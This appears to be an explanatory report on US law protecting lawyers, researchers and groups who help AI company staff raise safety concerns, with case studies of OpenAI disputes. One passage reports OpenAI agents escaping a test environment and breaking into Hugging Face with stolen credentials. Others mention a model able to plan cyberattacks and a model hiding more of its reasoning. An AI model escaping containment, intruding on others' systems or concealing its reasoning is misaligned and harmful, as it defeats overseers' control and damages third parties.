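# Legal protection for people who help AI company staff raise safety concerns

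## Who helps AI company staff raise safety concerns, and how do whistleblower laws work?

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation, usually their employer. Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation, which means harming someone because they, or a person linked to them, made or helped to make such a report. The United States has no general whistleblower law. In *Working with Whistleblowers as an Advocacy Organization*, the Government Accountability Project counts more than 60 federal laws, plus state and local ones, and they differ in almost every detail. Most of them, though, are written for employees who report misconduct by their employers, which is how the Congressional Research Service generally describes whistleblowers in its *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026).

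Employees rarely raise a safety concern without help. An engineer at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic who thinks a new model is dangerous may first talk to a lawyer, a whistleblower charity, a union organiser or an independent researcher. Each of these is an "outside adviser", meaning anyone who helps a developer's staff raise a concern but is not employed by the developer. An adviser the worker chooses to speak or act for them is also a "representative".

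### The five parts of a whistleblower law

Every whistleblower law has five parts: who is protected, for what act, against what harm, from whom, and with what remedy. The employee-protection section of US food law is a useful example. Suppose a laboratory technician at a frozen-food plant finds that a manager has changed a listeria test result from positive to negative.

The section covers the technician because she is an employee, a requirement most other people don't meet. Some statutes also cover job applicants, interns and volunteers, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds. Most federal laws give no rights to people outside the employment relationship, even a spouse whose own career suffers.

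Under the U.S. Code's *Employee protections*, a food plant employee may give information "to the employer, the Federal Government, or the attorney general of a State" about anything she reasonably believes violates federal food law. This applies even if she turns out to be wrong, or if reporting bad results is part of her job. Newspapers are not on the list of recipients. A report with the right subject, recipient and manner is a "protected disclosure". The section also covers disclosures by "any person acting pursuant to a request of the employee", so if she asks a lawyer to write to the Food and Drug Administration, the plant may not fire her over the letter. That wording protects her job but does not protect the lawyer.

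The plant may not dismiss her or discriminate against her in pay or conditions. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates these complaints, also counts demotion, lost hours, threats and blacklisting as retaliation. Most statutes cover about that much. The Ombuds office names several tactics that they tend to miss, including defamation suits, referrals for criminal investigation on a pretext, and "doxing", the malicious publication of someone's personal details. A company can use all three against people it has never employed.

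The ban applies to businesses that make, process, pack, transport, distribute, hold or import food. Congress has often legislated one industry at a time, and the Ombuds office notes that technology workers have no dedicated statute. They have to bring their case under some other law, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which deals with corporate fraud.

Under the U.S. Code, the technician has 180 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor, and someone else can file for her. Investigators then look for four elements that, according to OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025), are common to all 25 statutes the agency handles: a protected activity, the employer's knowledge of it, an adverse action, and a link between the activity and the action. If the department reaches no final decision within 210 days, she can go to federal court and ask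 for a jury. According to Workplace Fairness's *Food Safety Whistleblowers*, she can win her job back, back pay with interest, legal costs, and damages for such things as an injured reputation. Some other statutes have deadlines as short as 30 days, and one law for intelligence staff forbids retaliation but gives victims no way to seek relief.

### Why staff at AI developers look for outside help

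Contracts are the most immediate obstacle to raising concerns. Non-disclosure agreements bar people from revealing company information, and non-disparagement agreements bar them from criticizing the company, even when the criticism is based on public facts.

Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI made the second kind notorious. He had joined as a governance researcher in 2022, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, and he resigned in April 2024. OpenAI's exit papers contained a non-disparagement clause, and staff who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Kokotajlo refused. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that helps insiders at AI companies, describes what followed in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. In May he wrote that the equity came to about 85% of his family's net worth; press estimates ran from $1.7 million to $2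 million. On 17 May the news site Vox reported that the agreements barred people from acknowledging that they existed. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would not take back anyone's vested equity, and a memo to former staff stated that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". By the company's account, then, Kokotajlo kept his equity. He still had a duty of confidentiality to OpenAI under what he had signed when he joined.

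Lawrence Lessig, a professor at Harvard Law School, offered Kokotajlo free legal help after the Vox story, and Kokotajlo passed Lessig's name on to others who felt as he did. Lessig told Gazetteer SF that by mid-June he was representing 15 former OpenAI employees. He argued that California law treats vested options as wages, which a company cannot withhold to get a promise of silence. His clients still worried that OpenAI could sue them if they spoke.

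On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called on AI companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and no use of vested equity to punish it;
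- an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise;
- a culture in which staff may raise such concerns openly, so long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories wanted an outside body to hear concerns, but they sought protection from retaliation only for current and former employees. In response to the pressure, OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from theirs, and Anthropic removed similar terms. Equity still affects decisions about whether to speak. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, after four months and before any of his shares vested. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he no longer had anything to gain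 from the company's valuation.

AI company staff may want to report a danger that breaks no law. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose internal tests show that its new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get round, misdescribes the test results in public, and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold consider it "highly uncertain" whether any of this is illegal, and they see the same uncertainty in the legal position of an employee who reports it in confidence to a government agency. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill of May 2025, would help employees who may have no broken rule to point to, because it covers reports of danger as well as of crime. Twenty-two groups wrote to Congress in support of the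 bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee, in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, quotes them as saying that past disclosures by technology workers were "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal".

The evidence is also hard to interpret. Scores from a cyberattack test mean something only to a person who knows how the testers ran it and what a comparable model would have scored, whereas a forged listeria result needs little explanation. Bullock and Arnold point out that the people who built a model are often the only ones who can identify its risks. AIWI's founders, then working as OAISIS, spoke to more than 50 people in the field and reported in *Launching Third Opinion* that even insiders struggle to find out whether a concern is well founded. Few colleagues may understand the concern, there is little precedent for what is acceptable, and contacting an outside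 expert directly could reveal the insider's identity.

### The kinds of outside adviser

Private lawyers can do the most for a worker. They identify the statute that fits, choose the agency and the form of the report, negotiate with the employer, and sue if it retaliates. But they are expensive. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* gives $20,000 to $200,000 as a common range for legal fees in a retaliation case. In a clear fraud or securities case, a lawyer may work for 15 to 30% of whatever the government recovers, but if a worker warns about a model that breaks no law, there is no recovery to share. This is why it matters that some people work for free, as Lessig did. He was still speaking for OpenAI's former staff in April 2025, when he asked a federal court to hear twelve of them in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard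 in Elon Musk's lawsuit*).

Lessig's role as an outside adviser to workers differs from that of an in-house lawyer who turns whistleblower. An in-house lawyer who discovers a danger and reports it is an employee of the developer and has the developer as a client. The hard question in that case is how far the duty to keep a client's secrets permits a report at all. A lawyer whom the worker consults owes secrecy to the worker and has no job at the developer to lose.

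Non-profit legal groups offer much the same service as private lawyers at little or no cost. AIWI's *Contact Hub* profiles the main ones. The Government Accountability Project has defended more than 8,000 whistleblowers over 40 years, at reduced rates or free. Whistleblower Aid represented Frances Haugen, who exposed internal Facebook documents, and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former security chief. About half its cases come from the technology sector. A newer group, LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology), gives free advice and pays other lawyers' bills in US cases about AI safety. It also accepts a whistleblower's supporters, such as relatives and journalists, as clients. AIWI's entries for the comparable funds at Psst.org and The Signals Network list only whistleblowers as clients.

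Two groups, Psst.org and The Signals Network, concentrate on technology workers or see many of them. Psst.org lets workers describe a concern in an encrypted "Safe". Its lawyers can match similar accounts so that several people come forward together. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that this spares any one of them from going first. The Signals Network has helped whistleblowers since 2017. Besides legal help, it can arrange safe housing, psychological care and contact with the press. It had about 40 cases in a recent year, a third of them in technology. AIWI mostly refers people to other groups. It also gives these groups technical knowledge, since most have no AI expertise of their own, and runs Third Opinion, a service in which independent experts tell insiders whether their concerns are sound.

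Unions and staff coalitions help employees raise concerns as a group. In the days after Coxon's resignation, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Organisers do not expect to win formal union recognition, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, and look instead to US labour law's protection of "concerted activity", where two or more employees act together over working conditions. That protection does not cover safety demands unrelated to working conditions. The blog's author hopes that an organised staff would make companies more careful about dismissals such as OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026. Coalition members may help each other as outside advisers, as when an Anthropic engineer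 advises a friend at OpenAI, or as fellow employees, as when two OpenAI engineers help each other.

How safely a worker can talk to each of these people depends on two separate protections. A duty of confidentiality bars the adviser from voluntarily disclosing what they heard, while privilege prevents a court from compelling them to disclose it.

| Adviser | Must they keep the worker's confidence? | Can a court force disclosure? |
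|---|---|---|
| Lawyer whom the worker consults, private or non-profit | Yes, as a professional duty | Generally not: attorney-client privilege applies |
| Technical expert whom that lawyer brings in | Yes, through the lawyer | Generally not, if the lawyer needs the expert in order to advise |
| Technical expert reached through Third Opinion | Yes, but only under the service's terms and conditions | Yes |
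| Support-group staff who are not working under a lawyer | Only by policy or promise | Yes |
| Union organiser or staff coalition | Usually only by promise | Usually yes |

AIWI warns people who seek a referral to leave out all details of their concern, because the conversation is not legally privileged. Encryption does not make it privileged. The Government Accountability Project cautions that a hotline with excellent security may still leave a whistleblower without attorney-client privilege.

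### One concern, from doubt to report

Take Bullock and Arnold's imaginary company again, and an engineer there who ran the cyberattack tests.

1. *The doubt.* She reads her employer's public account of the tests and it does not match what she saw. She could complain to a manager, but Astral Codex Ten warns that a company can easily connect an internal complaint with a later leak. The Government Accountability Project's advice is to sound out colleagues, if she can do so without giving herself away. No adviser has seen anything yet.

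2. *The check.* From a private computer she sends Third Opinion a question that identifies neither her nor the company. The staff help her to sharpen it. In the worked example on AIWI's *Third Opinion* page, a worker's "Should my lab publish their model evals?" becomes a set of questions about what should decide the matter and what leading developers have done. Experts reply over about three weeks. They see no confidential material, and the service deletes the exchange after 21 days without activity. Its founders concede that a court could make them hand over whatever they still held.

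3. *The approach to a lawyer.* The answers worry her more. She contacts a legal group, again from a private device, and keeps the message short. The Signals Network, for instance, wants a brief timeline and the kind of help she needs, and AIWI tells its readers to attach no documents. At Psst.org only the legal team can decrypt a request, by AIWI's account.

4. *The consultation.* Now she describes the test results to a lawyer, and for the first time an adviser receives confidential material. They have to settle whether she may lawfully keep or copy any documents. The Government Accountability Project advises whistleblowers in doubt to keep none without a legal opinion, and to store what they do keep with their lawyer, since employers and agencies can reach a home or an office more easily. The lawyer also looks for a legal hook. The danger itself may break no rule, but a false public statement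 about it might interest the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors.

5. *The second opinion.* The lawyer cannot judge the test results and brings in a researcher who can. This is the second outsider to see confidential material, and the first who can fully understand it. AIWI advises insiders to involve experts in this way, through counsel, so that privilege covers what the expert writes and hears.

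6. *The report.* The lawyer, by now her representative, sends an agency a letter that sets out the results and what they mean, perhaps without naming her. The researcher may join a call to explain the scores to officials. The engineer's name can stay off the letter, but the lawyer's is usually on it.

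## What can be done to an outside adviser, and what limits it today?

A developer that learns of the engineer's letter can sue the lawyer who signed it, ask a judge to remove the lawyer from the case, demand the lawyer's files, or frighten staff out of talking to outsiders, though it cannot dismiss or demote the lawyer. A government can also withdraw a security clearance that the lawyer needs for work. The law limits all of these actions to some degree, but few of the limits come from whistleblower statutes, and most of them protect lawyers much more than researchers or support groups.

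### Trade secret and contract claims

Internal test results and model designs are often trade secrets, meaning information that its owner keeps confidential and that is valuable because competitors lack it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue people who acquire such information by improper means, or who then disclose or use it. Improper means include persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. A developer could therefore sue the researcher who asked the engineer for her scores, as well as the engineer.

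Prosecution is less likely. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter sets a maximum of ten years in prison for stealing trade secrets, and it also covers people who knowingly receive stolen secrets or conspire with the thief. But prosecutors must show that the accused meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that the offence would harm the owner. An unpaid adviser who wants a regulator to read a test report does not fit that description well.

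Late in the drafting of the 2016 Act, Congress added an immunity for whistleblowers so that, according to a paper from the law firm Troutman, employers could not "bully whistleblowers or other litigants" by threatening to sue them for trade secret theft. The immunity, in section 1833(b) of title 18, protects a person from liability under federal and state trade secret law for two kinds of disclosure. The first is disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, "either directly or indirectly", or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The second is including the secret in a court filing made under seal.

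For the people around the engineer, the wording seems to work out like this:

| Disclosure | Immune from trade secret claims? |
|---|---|
| The engineer shows her lawyer results that point to a breach of law | Yes |
| The lawyer passes them to an agency in confidence | Yes |
| The lawyer files them in court under seal | Yes |
| The lawyer shows them to a technical expert | Unclear |
| The engineer gives them to a non-lawyer, who takes them to an agency | Unclear |
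| The engineer shows them to a non-lawyer for advice alone | No |
| Anyone gives them to a journalist | No |
| Anyone reports a danger that breaks no law | No |

The lawyer can rely on the immunity because Congress gave it to "an individual", not just to employees. It is doubtful whether an organisation can. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012) the Supreme Court read "individual" in a different statute to mean a human being. If courts read it the same way here, a developer could sue a legal charity over a disclosure for which the charity's lawyer was immune.

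The technical expert is a harder case because Congress named only officials and attorneys as permitted recipients. A court might still treat the expert as part of the lawyer's team, as courts do when they apply attorney-client privilege, because the lawyer needs the expert to understand the scores. "Investigating" a suspected violation is also one of the permitted purposes. A support group with no lawyer would have to rely on the word "indirectly". An engineer who sends results to an agency through an intermediary has arguably disclosed them to the agency. That argument is much weaker if the group reads the material, advises her to drop the matter and forwards nothing to the agency.

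The word "solely" could also limit the immunity. If the engineer gives her lawyer the file partly to negotiate a better severance package, the company can argue that she had a second purpose. Congress also specified that the immunity does not excuse otherwise unlawful acts, such as accessing files without authorisation, so it would not protect an adviser who suggests that she look through folders she has no right to open.

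Few courts have applied the section. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company's employee had removed documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's claim because the record did not yet show that the employee met the conditions for immunity. Under that approach, the person sued has to prove the immunity as a defence, and it might not end a case early. According to Grimes, in *Immunity granted for first time under Defend Trade Secrets Act*, the first person to win the immunity was a dismissed manager whose former employer accused her of disclosing trade secrets to her attorney. She had made the disclosure under a court order, so her case offers little guidance for someone who consults a lawyer before any lawsuit. Both rulings concerned employees, and neither decided what an adviser may do with the material afterwards.

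Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with their staff, including contractors and consultants. If they leave it out, they can't recover extra damages or legal fees when they sue those workers, but they can still seek both from an outside adviser.

The immunity is also limited to liability "under any Federal or State trade secret law", so the developer could still sue the engineer for breaking her non-disclosure agreement. She may have other defences. Courts sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce a promise of secrecy, as a federal appeals court did in *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying* (1972), where surveyors had revealed that a client's oil well ran under a neighbour's land. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to keep people from contacting the commission. Most advisers have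 signed nothing with the developer, so it has no breach of contract claim against them. Outside evaluators are more exposed because they may accept confidentiality terms in return for access.

### Holding the company's privileged documents

The engineer's files may contain advice from the company's own lawyers, such as a memo on whether it has to disclose the cyberattack tests. The privilege in that memo belongs to the company, and an employee cannot give it up by taking a copy. If her lawyer studies and uses the memo, the company can ask a court to disqualify the lawyer from the case.

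California courts have removed lawyers from cases for how they handled the other side's privileged documents. In *Rico v. Mitsubishi Motors* (2007), a lawyer for people injured in a crash obtained the other side's notes of a strategy meeting and used them to question its experts. The state's Supreme Court upheld the disqualification of the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts. It held that a lawyer who comes across obviously privileged material should read no more than is needed to recognise it, then notify the other side. In *Clark v. Superior Court* (2011), an appeal court applied the rule to a law firm representing a former employee of the payments company VeriFone, who had kept documents when he left and given them to the firm. The firm had to leave the case.

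A client whose lawyer is disqualified may also have the suit dismissed. Three former executives, including a former general counsel, brought a fraud suit against Quest Diagnostics through a partnership they had formed. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit and the disqualification of their outside lawyers, because the former general counsel had revealed more of the company's confidential information than necessary.

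Privilege does not cover communications in which a client seeks a lawyer's help with a crime or fraud. Relying on this exception is risky for an adviser, because a judge may not rule on whether it applies until after the adviser has read the document. It is safer to have a separate lawyer, who will take no further part, sort the files first. Researchers have no right to represent clients in court, so they cannot lose it, but a judge can exclude them as expert witnesses, as *Rico* shows. The engineer then has to find someone else who can explain the tests.

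### Suits for interference and defamation

A developer that has no contract with an adviser can still sue the adviser for interference with a contract. It would argue that the adviser knew about an employee's non-disclosure agreement and induced the employee to break it. If the adviser has accused the company of something, the company can add a defamation claim. Even a weak suit costs money to defend. A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), punishes people who retaliate against someone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence, but prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

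California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, offers two strong defences. One is the litigation privilege in section 47(b) of its Civil Code, which is an immunity from being sued over communications, not a right to keep them secret. In *Silberg v. Anderson* (1990), the state's Supreme Court held that the statement must be part of a judicial or similar official proceeding, come from a litigant or other authorised participant, serve the aims of the proceeding and have some connection with it. The immunity applies even if the statement was malicious, and it covers nearly every tort except malicious prosecution. It extends to complaints that ask an agency to act, and to letters sent before a lawsuit if the sender is seriously considering one in good faith. Both lawyers and experts can claim it, including an expert who writes to an agency about the engineer's test results.

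The litigation privilege does not cover statements to the press. Michael Jackson's lawyers told reporters that a lawyer for the boy accusing Jackson was trying to extort money. That lawyer sued them, and in *Rothman v. Jackson* (1996) an appeal court held that the privilege did not protect their statements. The privilege also covers only communications, so it does not excuse taking files. In *Wentland v. Wass* (2005), an appeal court refused to apply it to a contract claim that someone had broken a confidentiality agreement.

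The other defence is California's anti-SLAPP law. A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a suit brought to punish people for speaking out or petitioning the government. Section 425.16 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets an adviser who is sued ask the court, normally within 60 days, to strike out the claim. The adviser must first show that the claim arises from protected speech or petitioning. The company must then show, with evidence, that the claim has at least minimal merit. Evidence-gathering generally stops until the court rules, and if the company fails, it pays the adviser's legal fees.

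This law can protect helpers who are not lawyers. In *Briggs v. Eden Council for Hope and Opportunity* (1999), landlords sued a non-profit that had counselled a tenant and helped with complaints against the landlords. The state's Supreme Court held that the law protected the group's statements in connection with official proceedings, even though the group was helping someone else with a grievance. An AI support group that helps the engineer prepare a complaint to an agency is in a similar position.

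California's anti-SLAPP law is a state procedure and cannot strike out a federal claim, so a suit under the Defend Trade Secrets Act would go on. Some other states have weaker laws or none. The California law also does not protect threats that amount to extortion. In *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006), a lawyer demanded a seven-figure sum from the dancer Michael Flatley and threatened otherwise to publicise a rape accusation against him and pass information to the authorities. The California Supreme Court treated the demand as extortion and let Flatley's suit proceed. An adviser who tells a developer to pay the engineer or face a report to the regulator risks having a court treat that demand the same way.

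### Subpoenas, and who can refuse them

A company involved in a lawsuit can subpoena people outside it, legally demanding documents or testimony, even if the lawsuit has nothing to do with the whistleblower. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it while it was defending a lawsuit by co-founder Elon Musk over the company's change from a non-profit to a more commercial structure. In October of that year, NBC News reported that at least seven groups had received subpoenas, including LASST, one of the legal groups that advise AI whistleblowers.

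Some of the demands covered much more than Musk. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog, the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices, partner groups and former employees his organisation had spoken to about the restructuring. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, wrote that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand for private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then campaigning for SB 53, a state AI safety bill that OpenAI had tried to influence and that became law in September.

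OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, and that this raised legitimate questions about who funded Encode and whether it was working with Musk. Calvin answered that Musk did not fund the group, and that such questions could not explain a demand for messages about SB 53. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great". Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about money but does less to justify asking for conversations with former staff.

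Encode objected and handed over no documents. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a timely written objection suspends the duty to produce documents until the other side obtains a court order. By Calvin's account, OpenAI never followed up on the objection, so the court did not rule in that dispute on whether Encode's conversations with former employees were protected. Calvin also noted that a magistrate judge had criticised how OpenAI gathered evidence in the Musk case more generally, but that was not a decision about the non-profits.

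A lawyer advising those former employees could have relied on attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made for the purpose of legal advice. It belongs to the client, and the lawyer has to assert it on the client's behalf. It has several limits that matter to a whistleblower:

- It protects what the engineer told her lawyer, but not the underlying facts. The company can still question her under oath about the tests.
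- A document that existed before she consulted the lawyer does not become privileged when she hands it over.
- Her identity as a client is usually not privileged. There are narrow exceptions: in *Baird v. Koerner* (1960) a federal appeals court let a lawyer withhold the names of taxpayers for whom he had sent the government an anonymous payment.
- She can lose the privilege by forwarding the advice to a friend or by writing from a work account. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011) a California appeal court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer from a company computer were not confidential.

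Most other advisers have no privilege of their own. Attorney-client privilege can extend to an expert who helps a lawyer, but only if the lawyer needs that help to understand what the client is saying. Courts trace this rule to *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which involved an accountant. Whether union officers have a privilege depends on the state. Illinois gives them one by statute, but a California appeal court declined to create one in *American Airlines v. Superior Court* (2003).

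Campaign groups and coalitions may be able to invoke the First Amendment to resist disclosing internal messages. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), a case about California's ban on same-sex marriage, a federal appeals court protected a campaign's private internal messages because disclosure would deter people from taking part in politics. The party seeking such messages must show that they are highly relevant and that the information is unavailable elsewhere. This protection is much less certain than attorney-client privilege because a judge weighs the need for the evidence each time. It also fits a group's internal planning better than an exchange between one engineer and one expert.

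The most practical protection for an adviser without privilege is to keep few records, as Third Opinion does by routinely deleting old exchanges. The deletion has to happen before legal trouble starts, because anyone who destroys documents after receiving a subpoena for them risks court sanctions.

### Punishing staff for talking to outsiders

A developer can also leave the adviser alone and discipline the employee. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 has become the main example in AI, though OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether that is what happened.

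In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, according to the Associated Press (2026). Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang, the third researcher, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at another non-profit, Redwood Research, to help analyse the agents' logs. The outside team had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

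METR was there as an evaluator, with OpenAI's consent, and talking to it was part of Korbak's job. It was not the researchers' advocate, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that they had asked it to represent them.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what followed. Security staff called in the three researchers and others and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators found some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear.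 A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

They describe different reasons. Korbak told the Journal that OpenAI cited a breach of trust because he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". On X he wrote that the company objected to how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang was accused of reading an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove that access, and that she opened the message by mistake and reported it immediately.

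On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking to The Information and argued that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to keep models' reasoning visible. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to do this. He said he had OpenAI's permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the draft he shared. The three wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and they worried that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to cut METR's access. They asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups.

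OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. In its statement of 9 October, which the Financial Express printed in full, it said there had been clear breaches of its policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

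OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company did not link the dismissals to contact with METR when it spoke to Fortune. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who talked to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they requested answers by 13 November.

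METR kept its place. In mid-November OpenAI named it as one of four outside assessors, but acknowledged that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Another of the four, Apollo Research, may interview only staff whom OpenAI selects, which might leave out an employee with a safety concern.

The dispute shows how little an outside contact can do when a developer disciplines the employee it spoke to. Whistleblower statutes list who can receive a protected disclosure, and an evaluator invited in by the company doesn't easily fit those lists. Even if the researchers proved that OpenAI had fired them for speaking to METR, any claim under such a statute would normally be theirs. METR would have lost its contacts inside the company and have no grounds to sue. The phone checks also show a limit to support groups' advice to use a private device. This keeps a conversation off the employer's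 systems, but it doesn't help much if the employer asks to see the device and treats disappearing messages as a sign of bad faith.

### Reprisal by a government

The clearest recent case of reprisal against a whistleblower's lawyer comes from outside AI. Mark Zaid advises staff of the CIA, the military and other agencies, which requires him to read classified material. In 2019 he represented the whistleblower whose complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump showed Zaid's photograph at a rally, called him a "sleazeball" and later suggested that he be sued for treason. In February 2025 Zaid sued on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The following month Trump directed agencies to revoke the security clearances of Zaid and others, and they did so without their usual individual review. The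 agencies told Zaid that he could no longer see even documents he had filed for current clients.

Zaid sued in May 2025. The government argued that judges may not review security clearance decisions, and it had a strong precedent in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), where the Supreme Court held that a review board could not second-guess an agency's prediction about whether a person would keep secrets. In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that courts may not make that prediction themselves, but held that they can review the method the government used. Zaid's complaint was about method. He claimed that the government had skipped the assessment altogether because of the clients he had represented, and Ali found that the government had not seriously rebutted the claim about its motive.

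On 23 December 2025 Ali blocked the revocation while the case continues. He found it likely that the government had retaliated against Zaid in breach of the First Amendment and had denied him due process, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*. He also concluded that the revocation interfered with the right of Zaid's clients to a lawyer of their choice. He thus treated an attack on the adviser as an injury to the people he advises, which whistleblower statutes seldom do.

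The government appealed on 6 January 2026. The next day it told the court that it would obey the order in the meantime, but left open the possibility that agencies would revoke Zaid's clearance again for new reasons, according to *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* (Foretek, 2026). Ali's reasoning does not rule this out, because he objected to the lack of an individual assessment. The Justice Department called his decision an "extraordinary order" that overrode the president's judgement on national security, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored*.

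Three appeal judges heard the case on 14 May 2026, together with the government's appeals over orders against four large law firms that had won in the lower courts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026), the government's lawyer argued that the president is not bound by the existing order on how agencies assess clearances. The firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, answered that Trump had bypassed a careful 13-step analysis to punish lawyers for their clients. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned in its supporting brief, *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, that such clearance revocations would make it harder for people in national security disputes to find a lawyer. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in July.

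Even if Zaid wins completely, his case would help advisers only against the government. The First Amendment doesn't restrict private companies, so an adviser could not rely on his case if OpenAI or Anthropic tried to punish them.

### How often this has happened to advisers in AI

No AI developer is publicly known to have sued an outside adviser for helping its staff raise a concern, or to have had one disqualified. The closest known case is the subpoena to LASST, a group that represents AI whistleblowers. But that subpoena arose from the Musk case and the fight over OpenAI's structure, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI was looking for LASST's clients. Greenblatt became a suspect in a leak inquiry, but the public accounts mention no legal action against him, and METR has since hired him.

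So there is little direct evidence. That would probably be true even if the danger were real, because companies send threatening letters in private and a lawyer who turns down a client out of fear leaves no record. Most of the specialist groups are also only a few years old and have handled few AI cases. Johnston's experience suggests one harm that a list of lawsuits would not include. He said insurers refused to cover the Midas Project after the subpoena.

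## Do US environmental, nuclear and mining laws protect a worker's representative?

Three federal environmental laws and the main mine safety law forbid retaliation against a worker's representative and let the representative bring a claim, even if they have never worked for the company. Under four other environmental and nuclear laws, only the worker can bring a claim. These laws deal with pollution, reactors and mines, so few AI disputes would come under them. But lawyers have argued over their wording for decades, and the results suggest how a similar clause for AI would fare in court.

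### Two wordings in seven laws

The four laws that protect only the worker are the Energy Reorganization Act (which deals with nuclear safety), the Clean Air Act, the Safe Drinking Water Act and the Toxic Substances Control Act. Under their "request wording", an employer may not punish an employee because the employee "(or any person acting pursuant to a request of the employee)" has done something the law protects, such as reporting a violation. The food safety law that covers the listeria technician has the same phrase.

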